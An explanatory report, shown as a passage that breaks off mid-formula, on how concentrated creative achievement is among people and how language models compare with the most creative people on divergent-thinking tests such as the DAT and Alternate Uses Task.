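# Can AI systems match the few people who produce most creative and innovative progress?

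## How creative achievement is distributed among people

Creativity is the production of ideas or works that are both new and of some value. Researchers have proposed many definitions, but Dean Simonton, a psychologist known for his statistical studies of eminent creators, observes in *Taking the U S Patent Office Criteria Seriously* that by far the most common one requires originality and usefulness. This definition excludes a random string of letters, which is new but useless, and a correct sum, which is useful but not new. Some researchers also require surprise, much as a patent examiner wants an invention to be non-obvious to someone who knows the trade. Innovation is the next step of putting a creative idea into use, as a product, a method or a result that other people build on.

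Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished historically new ideas, which nobody has had before, from personally new ideas, which are new only to the person who has them. A child who works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a personally new idea, perhaps by much the same mental steps as some ancient geometer, but has not advanced mathematics. Science, technology and the arts advance through historically new ideas, and a small minority of people produce a large share of the influential ones. This report calls that minority "the rare few."

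AI systems now outscore most people on many tests, but that doesn't settle whether they match the few people who produce most creative progress. Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and continue. Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a high score. To compare AI systems with these few people, it helps to know how few they are and whether they differ from their colleagues in ability, in output or only in luck.

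### How concentrated output is

The crudest measure is the number of papers a person writes. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and statistician, counted the entries against each name in a ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts*, covering only the letters A and B. He then did the same with a set of historical tables of physics that listed only outstanding contributions, so as to bring in quality as well as volume. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, reconstruct what he did. In both sources the number of authors fell off roughly as the square of the number of papers:

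$$a(n) = \frac{a(1)}{n^2}$$

where $a(n)$ is the number of authors with exactly $n$ papers. For every 100 authors with one paper there are 25 with two, 11 with three and a single author with ten. To turn this into shares of all authors, divide by the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which comes to π²/6, or about 1.645. So 1/1.645, about 61%, of authors have one paper, 15% have two, 7% have three, and some 6% have ten or more. (It is easy to slip here. Bensman and Smolinsky's own summary has 600 authors in every 1,000 writing one paper, 250 writing two, 111 writing three and 63 writing four, which is already 1,024 people.)

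A small share of authors writes a large share of the papers. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with ten or more write about 45% of all papers, while the 61% with only one write about 19%.

Lotka's chemists came close to this, with 3,991 of 6,891 (57.9%) having one entry. The exponents he fitted were 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. He obtained them by drawing a straight line through a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, which statisticians now regard as an unreliable way to identify this kind of distribution. He also left out of the fit every chemist with more than 30 entries and every physicist with more than 17, because the counts fluctuated too much in that range. This is a drawback because it excludes the most prolific people. One of them was the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, with 346 entries, although that total includes work by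 his coauthors because Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author alone.

Later studies disagree on whether Lotka's exponent of two holds. In *Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021), which covers research on brain concussion, 16,658 of 23,767 authors, or 70%, have one paper. The paper calls the inverse-square law a good fit, which seems generous because this share is about nine percentage points above the law's prediction. In a sample this large, the standard test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) would tolerate a gap of about one point. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) cites earlier findings that the law holds for the literature of dentistry and of international business but fails for nutrition research in Bangladesh, and that one researcher proposed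 an inverse fourth power for library science. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015), a survey of the statistical study of publications, adds that Lotka's formula alone is too simple because people's productivity varies over time and by subject. The exponent of two is best treated as a rule of thumb, and it is much safer to conclude only that the distribution is lopsided, with many authors writing one paper and a few writing many.

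Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed in 1963 that half of the papers in a field come from a group whose size is the square root of the field's total number of authors. That would be ten people in a field of 100, and 1,000 in a field of a million, or one in a thousand. People still often quote this rule, but it fits the data poorly. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's “square root law”* expresses the conjecture as a probability distribution and reports no empirical support for it as a model of publication productivity.

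Lotka's data don't fit the rule that the square root of the number of contributors produces half the work. By that rule, 83 of his 6,891 chemists would have written 11,467 of their 22,934 entries. But the chemists with more than 30 entries wrote only 3,818 between them. However those entries were divided, the top 83 chemists wrote at most about 26% of the total. The same calculation for the 1,325 physicists also gives an upper limit of about 26%. That is a large share for about 1% of the chemists and 3% of the physicists, but it is far less than half.

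Patents give one estimate of how many people in the United States invent anything. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked patent records to tax returns and found 1.2 million people who applied for or received a patent between 1996 and 2014. That is fewer than four in every thousand people, given a population of roughly 320 million, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that not every patent is a meaningful innovation. The people who produce most innovative progress are a small fraction of this group.

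### More attempts or better ones

Simonton attributes some people's many successes partly to the number of attempts they make. His equal-odds rule holds that a creator's successes rise roughly in proportion to attempts, so the hit rate stays the same as output grows. Someone whose papers succeed one time in fifty can expect one hit from 50 papers, and four hits and 196 misses from 200. Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* similarly describes geniuses as people who work on many diverse projects at once and produce an extraordinary amount, because they cannot tell beforehand which ideas will succeed.

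The equal-odds rule allows people to differ in their hit rates, as long as those rates do not depend systematically on how much they produce. *Strict Equal Odds* describes a way to check for such differences. If everyone had the same hit rate, chance alone would determine how widely creators scatter around the line relating hits to attempts. Wider scatter than chance would produce means that some people do succeed more often per attempt, while significantly narrower scatter is strong evidence against the rule.

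*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) measures how much individual scientists differ in impact. Of the 2,887 physicists it studied, all with careers of at least 20 years, only 5% ever wrote a paper that had at least 200 citations after ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won his for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. When Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, the resulting careers looked just like the real ones. Physicists tend to produce their most cited work in the first 20 years of their careers, but changes in how much they publish explain this entirely.

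Random timing might suggest that success is pure luck. It isn't, or at least the simplest version of pure luck fails. If every paper were a draw from one common pot, two physicists with equally many papers should have similar records, and the actual records differ enormously. People with a very highly cited best paper also tend to have other papers that do well. So Sinatra and colleagues wrote the impact $c$ of a paper as a product:

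$$c = Q \times p$$

Here $p$ is the project's potential, drawn at random for each project from a distribution that is the same for all scientists. $Q$ is the scientist's own multiplier, which stays constant throughout their career.

If a project has $p$ = 5, a physicist with a $Q$ of 1.2 turns it into a paper with 6 citations, and one with a $Q$ of 10 turns it into a paper with 50. If both write 100 papers, the luckiest project each has will have a $p$ of about 25, so their best papers get about 30 and 250 citations. If both then double their output, the low-$Q$ physicist's best paper gains 7 citations and the high-$Q$ physicist's gains more than 50. This is compatible with equal odds, because doubling the number of papers still roughly doubles the number of hits, for any fixed definition of a hit. But the size of the biggest hit grows slowly, from a level that depends on $Q$.

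On a logarithmic scale, the fitted variance of $p$ is 0.93 and that of $Q$ is 0.21, so luck ($p$) accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between papers. Over a career the draws of $p$ average out, leaving the effect of $Q$. A $Q$ of 10 is about three standard deviations above the mean, which implies that roughly one in 700 of these physicists, or four people in the whole sample, have a $Q$ at least that high.

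A creator can therefore excel by making more attempts, by having a higher $Q$, or both, and the model can be used to estimate how many more attempts would make up for a lower $Q$. A physicist with a median $Q$ of about 2.5 needs a project with $p$ = 100 to write a paper with 250 citations. On the fitted curve, a project that good turns up about once in 15,000. The physicist with a $Q$ of 1.2 needs a better project, which turns up about once in 400,000. These figures extend the curve far beyond any real career, so they are only orders of magnitude, but they show why nobody makes up for a low $Q$ by working harder. A machine that can make far more attempts than a person might be able to, at least in principle. However, the attempts in the model are finished, published papers, and a whole profession of readers picks out the good ones by citing them, so 400,000 unsorted drafts would not be equivalent.

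It is much less clear what $Q$ consists of than how to calculate it. $Q$ can reflect at least some of a scientist's taste, the ability to tell before the result is known which problems and ideas are worth pursuing, even though the model has scientists picking projects at random. Sinatra and colleagues estimate $Q$ from a person's average impact (on the log scale), so anyone who consistently chose better projects would have a higher $Q$. Good execution and a famous laboratory would also raise it, and the estimate doesn't separate their effects from those of taste.

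Fame is the most worrying of these. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites earlier research that used misprints repeated from one reference list to the next to infer that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. It then shows that an upgraded model of random copying could also account for the findings behind $Q$. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics stays the same if $Q$ reflects education, institution or anything else that lasts, and that their sample leaves out everyone who quit science early.

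There is evidence that $Q$ is stable. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the values from the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than chance would explain. Ranking by $Q$ also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking by total citations, and ranking by number of papers did worst of all the methods tried. Neither result rules out the fame explanation, since fame also lasts and prize committees notice it.

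The pattern also holds outside physics. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the same product of a personal factor and a random one reproduces the careers in its data on creative fields beyond science, including the random timing of the best work. The model falls short within a single career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) finds that people have spells in which their work is well above their own usual level, which a constant $Q$ cannot capture. But the hot-streak model gives the same predictions for comparisons between people, which are what matter for the rare few. It therefore seems well supported that some people's work has persistently more impact per attempt, though nobody has fully explained why.

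### Whether the few cause the progress

The evidence so far concerns who gets cited, and the few most cited scientists could still depend on the work of many others. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset held that experimental science advances largely through the work of mediocre people, each adding a small piece. In 1972 the American sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this the Ortega hypothesis and tested it on physics. They reasoned that if great work depends on ordinary work, physicists who do great work should cite ordinary work, and they found that these physicists mostly didn't. Economists who study science still cite the Coles for the view that only a tiny minority contributes to scientific progress through published research.

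The Coles' citation test is weaker than it looks because some contributions go uncited. When a careful, widely used measurement goes into a handbook, people cite the handbook instead of the original paper. A negative result that saves a colleague a wasted year may never be cited. And if scientists copy most of their citations from one another, citations will be more concentrated than influence is. The Coles showed that a few scientists get nearly all the visible credit, but not that science could do without the others.

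Simultaneous discovery is the other reason for doubt. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The American sociologist Robert Merton collected many such cases and argued that they are the normal pattern in science. On this view, a discovery comes when the field is ready for it, and without the discoverer it would come only a little later. In his memoir, *My scientific genealogy and the Toronto ACDC Laboratory, 1988–2022*, a biomedical scientist writes that it is hard to believe others would not have found the structure of DNA within a year or two of Watson and Crick. He says the same of his own laboratory's best discoveries.

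This is one scientist's opinion. If he is right, the other investigators in the case of DNA would probably have been Rosalind Franklin, Maurice Wilkins and Linus Pauling, who were all working on the structure. None of them was an average scientist. Simultaneous discovery shows that a particular member of the few is replaceable, usually by another member. Merton saw no conflict between multiple discovery and genius. He thought of a genius as someone whose discoveries many other scientists would eventually have made between them, but over a longer time.

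An ideal experiment would remove leading scientists at random, and sudden deaths come close to that. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce, chosen by criteria such as research funding, citations, patents and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 112 had died suddenly and unexpectedly while still active, at an average age of 57. Each had worked with 47 coauthors on average. The study matched every coauthor with a scientist who had a similar career and publication record but whose own star collaborator had lived. It then compared how the output of the two groups changed.

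After the star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Across 47 coauthors, that equals losing the output of two to four of them, in addition to the work the star would have produced. MIT News, reporting on an early version of the study, said the decline began only several years after the death, so disruption to unfinished projects cannot fully explain it.

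The losses were larger for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's and for coauthors of the most cited stars. They were no larger for coauthors of stars with good connections to the National Institutes of Health, the main funder, which is evidence against the idea that stars mostly help their coauthors get grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* compares the collaborators of stars who died suddenly with those of living stars and finds no difference in how their networks of coauthors evolved, which suggests that their other collaborations continued as before.

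The effect on a whole field is almost the opposite. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined a larger set of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some after a long illness. It used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify the small subfields around each star's recent papers, and compared these with matched subfields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published fewer articles in the subfield, while everyone else published more, by 8.6% on average according to the working-paper version. The extra articles came mostly from people who had not been active in the field before. These articles drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

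Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter outsiders. The stars do not appear to have used money or editorial power to keep them away. Most of the new entry came in fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. In some tight-knit fields, the collaborators left behind could still regulate who got in.

A star scientist helps the people around them but also holds a place that others would fill, sometimes with better or at least fresher work. Neither finding fits the view that progress depends on particular geniuses, but they don't support Ortega either. The newcomers wrote highly cited papers, so they look more like top scientists from neighboring fields than like average scientists. Settling the matter would take an experiment that removes a field's whole top tier at once, and nobody has one. Both studies also cover only the life sciences, and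 Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the later result to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small.

Most plausibly, a small group of people does cause a large share of progress, but membership of that group is much less fixed than its members' fame suggests. More people are able to do the work than are doing it.

### Who gets the chance

Bell and colleagues come nearest to estimating how many more people could become inventors. They used tax records to trace American inventors back to childhood and found large differences by background. Children of parents in the top 1% of incomes are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. White children are more than three times as likely as Black children. Men make up 82% of inventors aged 40.

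Inherited ability might explain some of this, so Bell and colleagues examined school records for 2.5 million children in New York City. Maths scores at about age eight predict later patenting very well, but they account for less than a third of the patenting gap between children from high-income and low-income families. Among children at the top of their class, poor children are still much less likely to invent than rich ones. Test scores at about age 13 account for half of the gap, probably because poorer children fall behind in the years between. Bell and colleagues concede, however, that a maths test is an imperfect measure of inventive ability.

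The stronger evidence concerns what children see around them. Among people who now live in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley are especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up around the medical-device firms of Minneapolis are especially likely to patent medical devices. The pattern holds even for very narrow categories. A child whose parent holds a patent in amplifiers is much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas. Girls tend to follow the women inventors in their area, not the men. Genes seem unlikely to explain patterns this specific.

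Children who move to a more inventive area become more likely to invent, and the effect is larger the younger they move. Bell and colleagues estimate that moving from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%. If women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented at the rate of white men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have four times as many inventors.

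Judging by citations, the fourfold increase would not be only in minor patents. Patents by inventors from under-represented groups are cited about as often as anyone else's, and these groups are just as scarce among high-impact inventors as among inventors in general. If the barriers kept out only people with weak ideas, the patents of those who got through would be cited more often than other people's.

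This matters for comparing AI systems with people, because rarity is easy to mistake for difficulty. If a lack of exposure and money keeps out three potential inventors for every one who gets in, then more people have the ability to invent than actually invent. An AI system could in principle match inventors' ability and still only have an ability that a fair number of people share. This applies to inventors in general, but a $Q$ of 10 was rare even among physicists who had all had 20 years of opportunity.

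### Percentiles and headcounts

Reports on AI systems often say that a system did better than 90% or 99% of people. A system can reach the second figure without coming close to the few people who produce most creative progress. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, the remaining 1% is 82 million. At 99.9% there are still 8.2 million people ahead, and at 99.99% there are 820,000.

These can be compared with the groups in the studies above. Over 19 years, 1.2 million people in the United States applied for or received a patent. The later of the two studies of star scientists drew on an elite of 12,935 people across several decades of the American life sciences, which is a generous definition of the few. A system would have to outperform about 99.9998% of everyone alive to place in a group of that size.

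Most of the 82 million do no notable creative work, and some of them never had the chance. Ranking high on a test is different from being one of the rare few, and separate evidence is needed to show how closely creativity test scores follow real achievement. Even with a perfect test, the small number of such people would make comparison difficult. Researchers compare AI systems with samples of people, and a random sample of 100,000 would contain, on average, 0.16 members of a worldwide group of 12,935. If a system outscored everyone in that sample, there would still be about an 85% chance that the sample included no one from that group.

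## What creativity tests show about the average and the top

Most claims that AI systems are more creative than most people come from tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied answers to an open question. Psychologists designed these tests for people, but they also suit research on language models because the answers are short and software can score thousands of them. The two tests used most in this research are the Divergent Association Task (DAT) and the older Alternate Uses Task.

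### How the tests work

The DAT asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible in all their meanings and uses. A program looks up a vector for each word, which is a long list of numbers reflecting the other words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog," have vectors that point in similar directions. The score uses only the first seven valid words, which leaves room for a few misspellings:

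$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and 21 is the number of pairs among seven words. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a high score means the words are far apart on average. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100.

In an example from the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, someone of average creativity might write cat, dog and hamster, while a highly creative person might write galaxy, velvet and hurricane. Suppose, using illustrative round numbers, that the cosines in the first list are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The distances are then 20, 40 and 50, and the list scores 37. If the cosines in the second list are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the distances are 90, 80 and 90, and the list scores 87.

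One close pair has less effect in a full list of seven words. If every pair is 85 apart except for one as close as cat and dog, the score falls by about three points, to 82. A word earns no extra points for being interesting or useful. Jay Olson, the psychologist who developed the test, said in Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021) that it measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity."

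In the Alternate Uses Task, people list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick or a pen. *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* describes a typical way to score it. Fluency is the number of answers. Three raters mark each answer's originality from 1 to 5, and a person's originality score is the average over all their answers. Flexibility is the number of categories the answers fall into. In an example from *The impact of binaural beats on creativity*, folding paper into a hat and using it for origami count as one category, and writing a note on it counts as another, so someone who gives all three answers scores three for fluency and two for flexibility. Many studies also score elaboration, the amount of detail.

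Fluency means little for a language model, which will usually list as many uses as the prompt requests. Originality is more informative and, unlike in the DAT, a rater can mark down an answer that makes no sense as a use.

### The largest comparison

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared the DAT scores of language models with those of 100,000 people. Half of the participants were men and half were women, a fifth were from each of five age groups, and about 80% were from the United States. They volunteered after hearing about the test from news articles, social media or word of mouth, so they had some interest in the subject, which may have raised their scores.

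The models included GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3 from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. GPT-4 scored above the human mean, but the later GPT-4-turbo did significantly worse than GPT-4. To check that the models were following the DAT instructions, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also asked them simply to list ten words. Every model scored higher with the DAT instructions.

They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Raising it increased GPT-4's scores substantially and made it repeat words less often from one list to the next. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also scored higher when prompted to choose words with varied etymologies. The human participants had no such hint, so the best model scores partly reflect the skill of the person who wrote the prompt.

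The study appeared as a preprint in May 2024, and *Scientific Reports* published it on January 21, 2026. By then GPT-4 was almost three years old, so news stories that presented the result as the state of AI in 2026 described models from 2023 and 2024.

In the published study, the top half of the participants had a higher mean score than any of the models, according to the online magazine Silicon Canals. The University of Toronto, where Olson works, reports that the gap was wider for the top 25% of people and wider still for the top 10%.

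This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds. The top tenth of any group has a higher mean than the top half, so the gap had to widen. If DAT scores follow a bell curve, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, the top quarter about 1.3 and the top tenth about 1.75. A model falls short of the top half's average if its mean score is below roughly the 79th percentile of people, so the finding is compatible with a model that outscores three-quarters of the participants.

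The comparison also treats people and models differently. It selects the people with the highest scores and uses those same scores to represent them, although some of them probably did better than they usually would, while each model's figure is an average over its good and bad attempts. It would be fairer to retest the top scorers, or to choose creative people by some other measure and then give them the test.

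GPT-4's own position is also uncertain. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on the DAT when it always chose its most probable next word. On a bell curve, that is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the same as the average of the top tenth. They also found that adding randomness raised other models' scores but not GPT-4's, whereas Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's scores a lot. The two studies used the same test and nominally the same model, but their results differ on whether it reaches the top tenth.

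Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also had models write haikus, film synopses and very short stories. The models came close to human performance but fell short of highly creative people. No readers judged the texts; software scored them on how widely they ranged in meaning and how hard they were to compress. People's haikus scored well, perhaps because people strayed further than the models did from nature, the traditional subject of a haiku. Straying from the subject may be creative, but a careless writer who ignored it would get the same credit.

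### Similar averages and different spreads

A second large study reached a different result for the average and a similar one for the top. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports that Haipeng Shen and Dawei Wang, both of the University of Hong Kong, compared the DAT scores of about 10,000 people in Asia, North America, Europe and Australia with those of about 200,000 responses from language models.

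People and AI models both averaged about 79, according to *Beating the Bot* (2026) in the University of Hong Kong's magazine, the HKU Bulletin. But people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while the models' scores stayed between 70 and 85. The models had about 20 times as many attempts, which should have given them more chances at an extreme score, so sample size alone doesn't explain their narrow range. The models also used a much smaller set of words than people did.

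An earlier version of the study, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that telling a model to take the test as a creative genius such as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs significantly lowered its score. Repeatedly telling it to think more creatively led it to give fake answers. It is hard to tell beforehand whether a prompt will help or hurt.

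Shen attributes the equal averages to language models learning from human text, but this can't be the whole explanation, because different models score very differently. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, gave 14 models the DAT 100 times each in February 2025. A small version of DeepSeek R1 averaged at the 23rd percentile of human scores, while Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an early version of Grok averaged above the 80th.

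Individual lists varied even more, from below the 1st percentile to the 99.78th, so a language model does sometimes produce a list that outscores more than 99% of people, at least on this test. Such lists are rare, and neither a model's mean score nor its best score shows how often they occur.

Results on the Alternate Uses Task were more consistent. Every model's average fell between the 66th and the 78th percentile of a comparison group of 151 people. However, only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached that group's top 10%. The cutoff is rough because the top 10% is only about 15 people, but no plausible error in it would raise 0.28% to 10%.

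The models score high on average but have so few top scores because their results cluster. Their results had a standard deviation of 10 around the 71st percentile, compared with about 29 for people, who are by definition spread evenly from the 0th to the 100th percentile. The models' results are therefore usually better than the average person's but seldom reach the 90th percentile.

How much that matters depends on whether a model should be judged on a single attempt. At a success rate of 0.28%, and if attempts are independent, a model needs about 245 attempts for an even chance of at least one answer in the top tenth. A model can make that many attempts far more easily than a person can, but a person or program would then have to recognize the one good answer among them.

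### Actors and students

Two studies from 2025 compared models with more specific groups of people and reached opposite conclusions. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) used a free-association test. A model received a seed word, gave three associations and extended each into a chain of 20 words. The score measured how far apart in meaning the words in a chain were. The human scores came from an earlier study of a representative sample of American adults and a group of professional actors.

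The models near the top of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, did about as well as the general adult group. The actors did better than every other group. The highest scores were close, at 0.850 for people and 0.825 for models, but the lowest were much further apart, at 0.346 for people and 0.689 for models.

This is better evidence of a human lead at the top than either of the large DAT studies, because the actors counted as creative by profession rather than by their test scores. It still calls for caution, because actors may have more practice at this kind of exercise than most people. Qiu and Hu also ran nearly all the models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most predictable continuation. And people, especially the actors, more often made links unrelated to meaning, such as links through sound or, it seems, personal experience.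 A score based on distance in meaning rewards such links whether or not there was a good reason for them.

*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) compared 24 students with 24 models on eight tasks that involved inventing words and figures of speech. In one task, they made up a compound that starts with a given word, such as "icetomb" from "ice." In another, they made up new names for familiar things, such as "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48, a statistically significant difference. The students did slightly better on only one task, finding harsher and milder ways to say the same thing.

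The students studied English but were not native speakers, a serious handicap in a test of wordplay. A tool that uses GPT-4 scored the answers. Its scores generally correlate well with human judgment, but it might favor phrasing that a language model would produce. The best student scored 0.56, above the average model. This is weak evidence about the most creative people, because a group of 24 students would include someone exceptional only by luck.

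Studies therefore disagree partly because they compare AI with different people. Non-native students are easier to beat at English wordplay than professional actors are at free association. The studies also use different tests. GPT-4 outscored 96% of people in Chen and Ding's version of the DAT, and Haase and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which it averaged the 83rd percentile. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite earlier research that placed GPT-4 in the top 1% for originality on the Torrance Tests, an older set of verbal and drawing exercises. They also cite one study in which people beat GPT-3 at the Alternate Uses Task and another, with a different scoring method, in which GPT-3 won.

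*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity* (2026) reviews this literature and likewise attributes the contradictions to differences in method. It also finds that in several of the studies, a model beats the average person while a small group of highly creative people consistently beats the model. Because this pattern recurs across different tests, it is more credible than any single result, at least for models up to early 2025.

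### A test that random words can win

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used the DAT to score 500 lists of ten nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. Drawing words at random involves no creativity, yet no family of models scored higher than the random lists at any temperature. Most families scored higher when prompted to maximize their DAT score than when given the normal instructions.

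The random lists may have scored well partly because the usual word vectors exaggerate the distance between rare words, and a random draw from a dictionary contains many of them. Nakajima and colleagues therefore switched to vectors less sensitive to how common a word is, but the random lists still scored highest.

The test is still useful for people. After someone writes "ocean", words like "wave" and "fish" come to mind, and a high score requires avoiding such associations. People who are good at that also tend to do well on other creativity tests. A random draw has no associations to avoid, so its high score isn't evidence of creativity. It is unclear where language models fall between these two cases. Nakajima and colleagues report that even Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, beat people in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' comparison. That is odd if the test measures an ability that matters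 for difficult creative work.

An agent with access to the word vectors could also easily beat the best human scores without becoming any more creative. It could write a short program that searches the dictionary for the seven nouns with the greatest average distance between them, and that list would very probably score higher than anyone who has taken the test.

Nakajima and colleagues propose a harder version of the test, in which the words must differ from one another but all relate to a cue. For the cue "unity," Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with words including "fragmentation," "harmony" and "coalition." Smaller, faster models generally scored best. Larger models chose less varied words that stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models reliable also makes them conventional, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

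The ranking depends on how the test scores relevance. A model passes the relevance requirement if its words are closer to the cue than random words are, by a statistically reliable margin. Every model passed, so only variety determined the ranking. A stricter requirement would favor the larger models, which makes it premature to conclude that small models are more creative. The human benchmark came from only 11 people, too few to show how the most creative people would score.

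### Whether newer models have closed the gap

None of these studies settles whether the gap at the top persists in models from late 2025 and 2026. Haase and colleagues tested models available in early 2025, and the models in Qiu and Hu's study date from May 2025 or earlier. Nakajima and colleagues published in January 2026, but they compared models with random lists and one another, not with the most creative people.

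The trend before that is also unclear. Haase and colleagues conclude that models had not become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months. The DAT scores support this well: GPT-4o averaged 77.3 in 2025, while GPT-4 had averaged 84.6 in a 2023 study. A seven-point drop is large on this test, about what a list of words would lose if two or three of its pairs were as close in meaning as cat and dog.

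Their case is much weaker for the Alternate Uses Task, where the originality score rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3.67 across the 2025 models. This large rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the comparison had very few data points, so the result shouldn't count as evidence that nothing changed. Qiu and Hu found that each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher than the one before.

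The gap may well have closed since then, or it may have widened if further training has made models more conventional. Progress in mathematics or programming, where answers need to be correct, doesn't show how the gap has changed, because these tests measure how varied the answers are.

### From test scores to achievement

Even an up-to-date result would not show how well a high score predicts creativity outside tests. The DAT correlates with the Alternate Uses Task and with some problem-solving tasks, but those are also tests. Haase and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and other measures related to creativity, the strongest for any individual trait in that analysis. Squaring 0.27 gives about 7%, which is the share of the variation between people on those measures that divergent thinking accounts for.

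Most of the measures behind such correlations are also far removed from the achievements at issue here. Psychologists distinguish everyday creativity, such as improvising a meal or finding a clever way to fix a door, from eminence, meaning work that changes a field. Haase and colleagues note that high-level creativity in science and the arts also requires people to refine and test ideas, and others to recognize the result. A test that lasts a few minutes doesn't measure any of this. Divergent thinking may matter more for eminence than for everyday creativity, but it could also matter less, for instance if nearly everyone who becomes a scientist already has enough of it.

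If we generously assume that the correlation of 0.27 holds up to the highest achievement, and that test scores and achievement both follow bell curves, then about one in five people in the top tenth on the test would also be in the top tenth for achievement, compared with one in ten by chance. Only about one in 2,400 of them would be among the top one in 10,000 for achievement. A model that reached the top tenth on the test would therefore have matched a group in which almost no one will ever change a field.

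Under the same assumptions, a low score is equally weak evidence. People in the top one in 10,000 for achievement would average only about the 86th percentile on the test, and roughly six in ten of them would score below the top tenth. A model that scores below the top tenth therefore doesn't necessarily lack what they have.

Both calculations use a correlation that researchers measured in people, and it may not hold for models. In people, the ability to think of unusual uses for a brick tends to go with many other abilities, but this may not be true of language models. Qiu and Hu come closest to checking this. Their association scores rank 30 models in much the same order as people's votes on the models' creative writing, with a correlation of 0.74. But the correlation with votes on the models' answers in general is 0.66, so much of what the test measures could be overall quality. Writing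 short pieces that readers vote for is also very different from historic achievement.

None of these studies tested people whose work had already changed a field, which a direct comparison between models and the rare few would require. The actors came closest, but Qiu and Hu describe them only as professionals with higher creative abilities.

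## Producing many different ideas

A language model can keep producing ideas for as long as someone pays for the computing. This may be its best chance of matching the few people who produce most progress, since enough attempts could in principle make up for a low $Q$. But a repeated idea doesn't count as a new attempt, so success depends on how many different ideas the model can produce.

### How a language model produces an idea

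A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same prompt can lead to different answers.

Suppose someone asks a model for a metaphor about time, and it has written "Time is a" so far. It might give "river" a probability of 60%, "thief" 30% and "glacier" 10%. The word it draws next largely settles the idea, and the words after it only fill in the details.

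Temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is, changes each probability $p_i$ as follows:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

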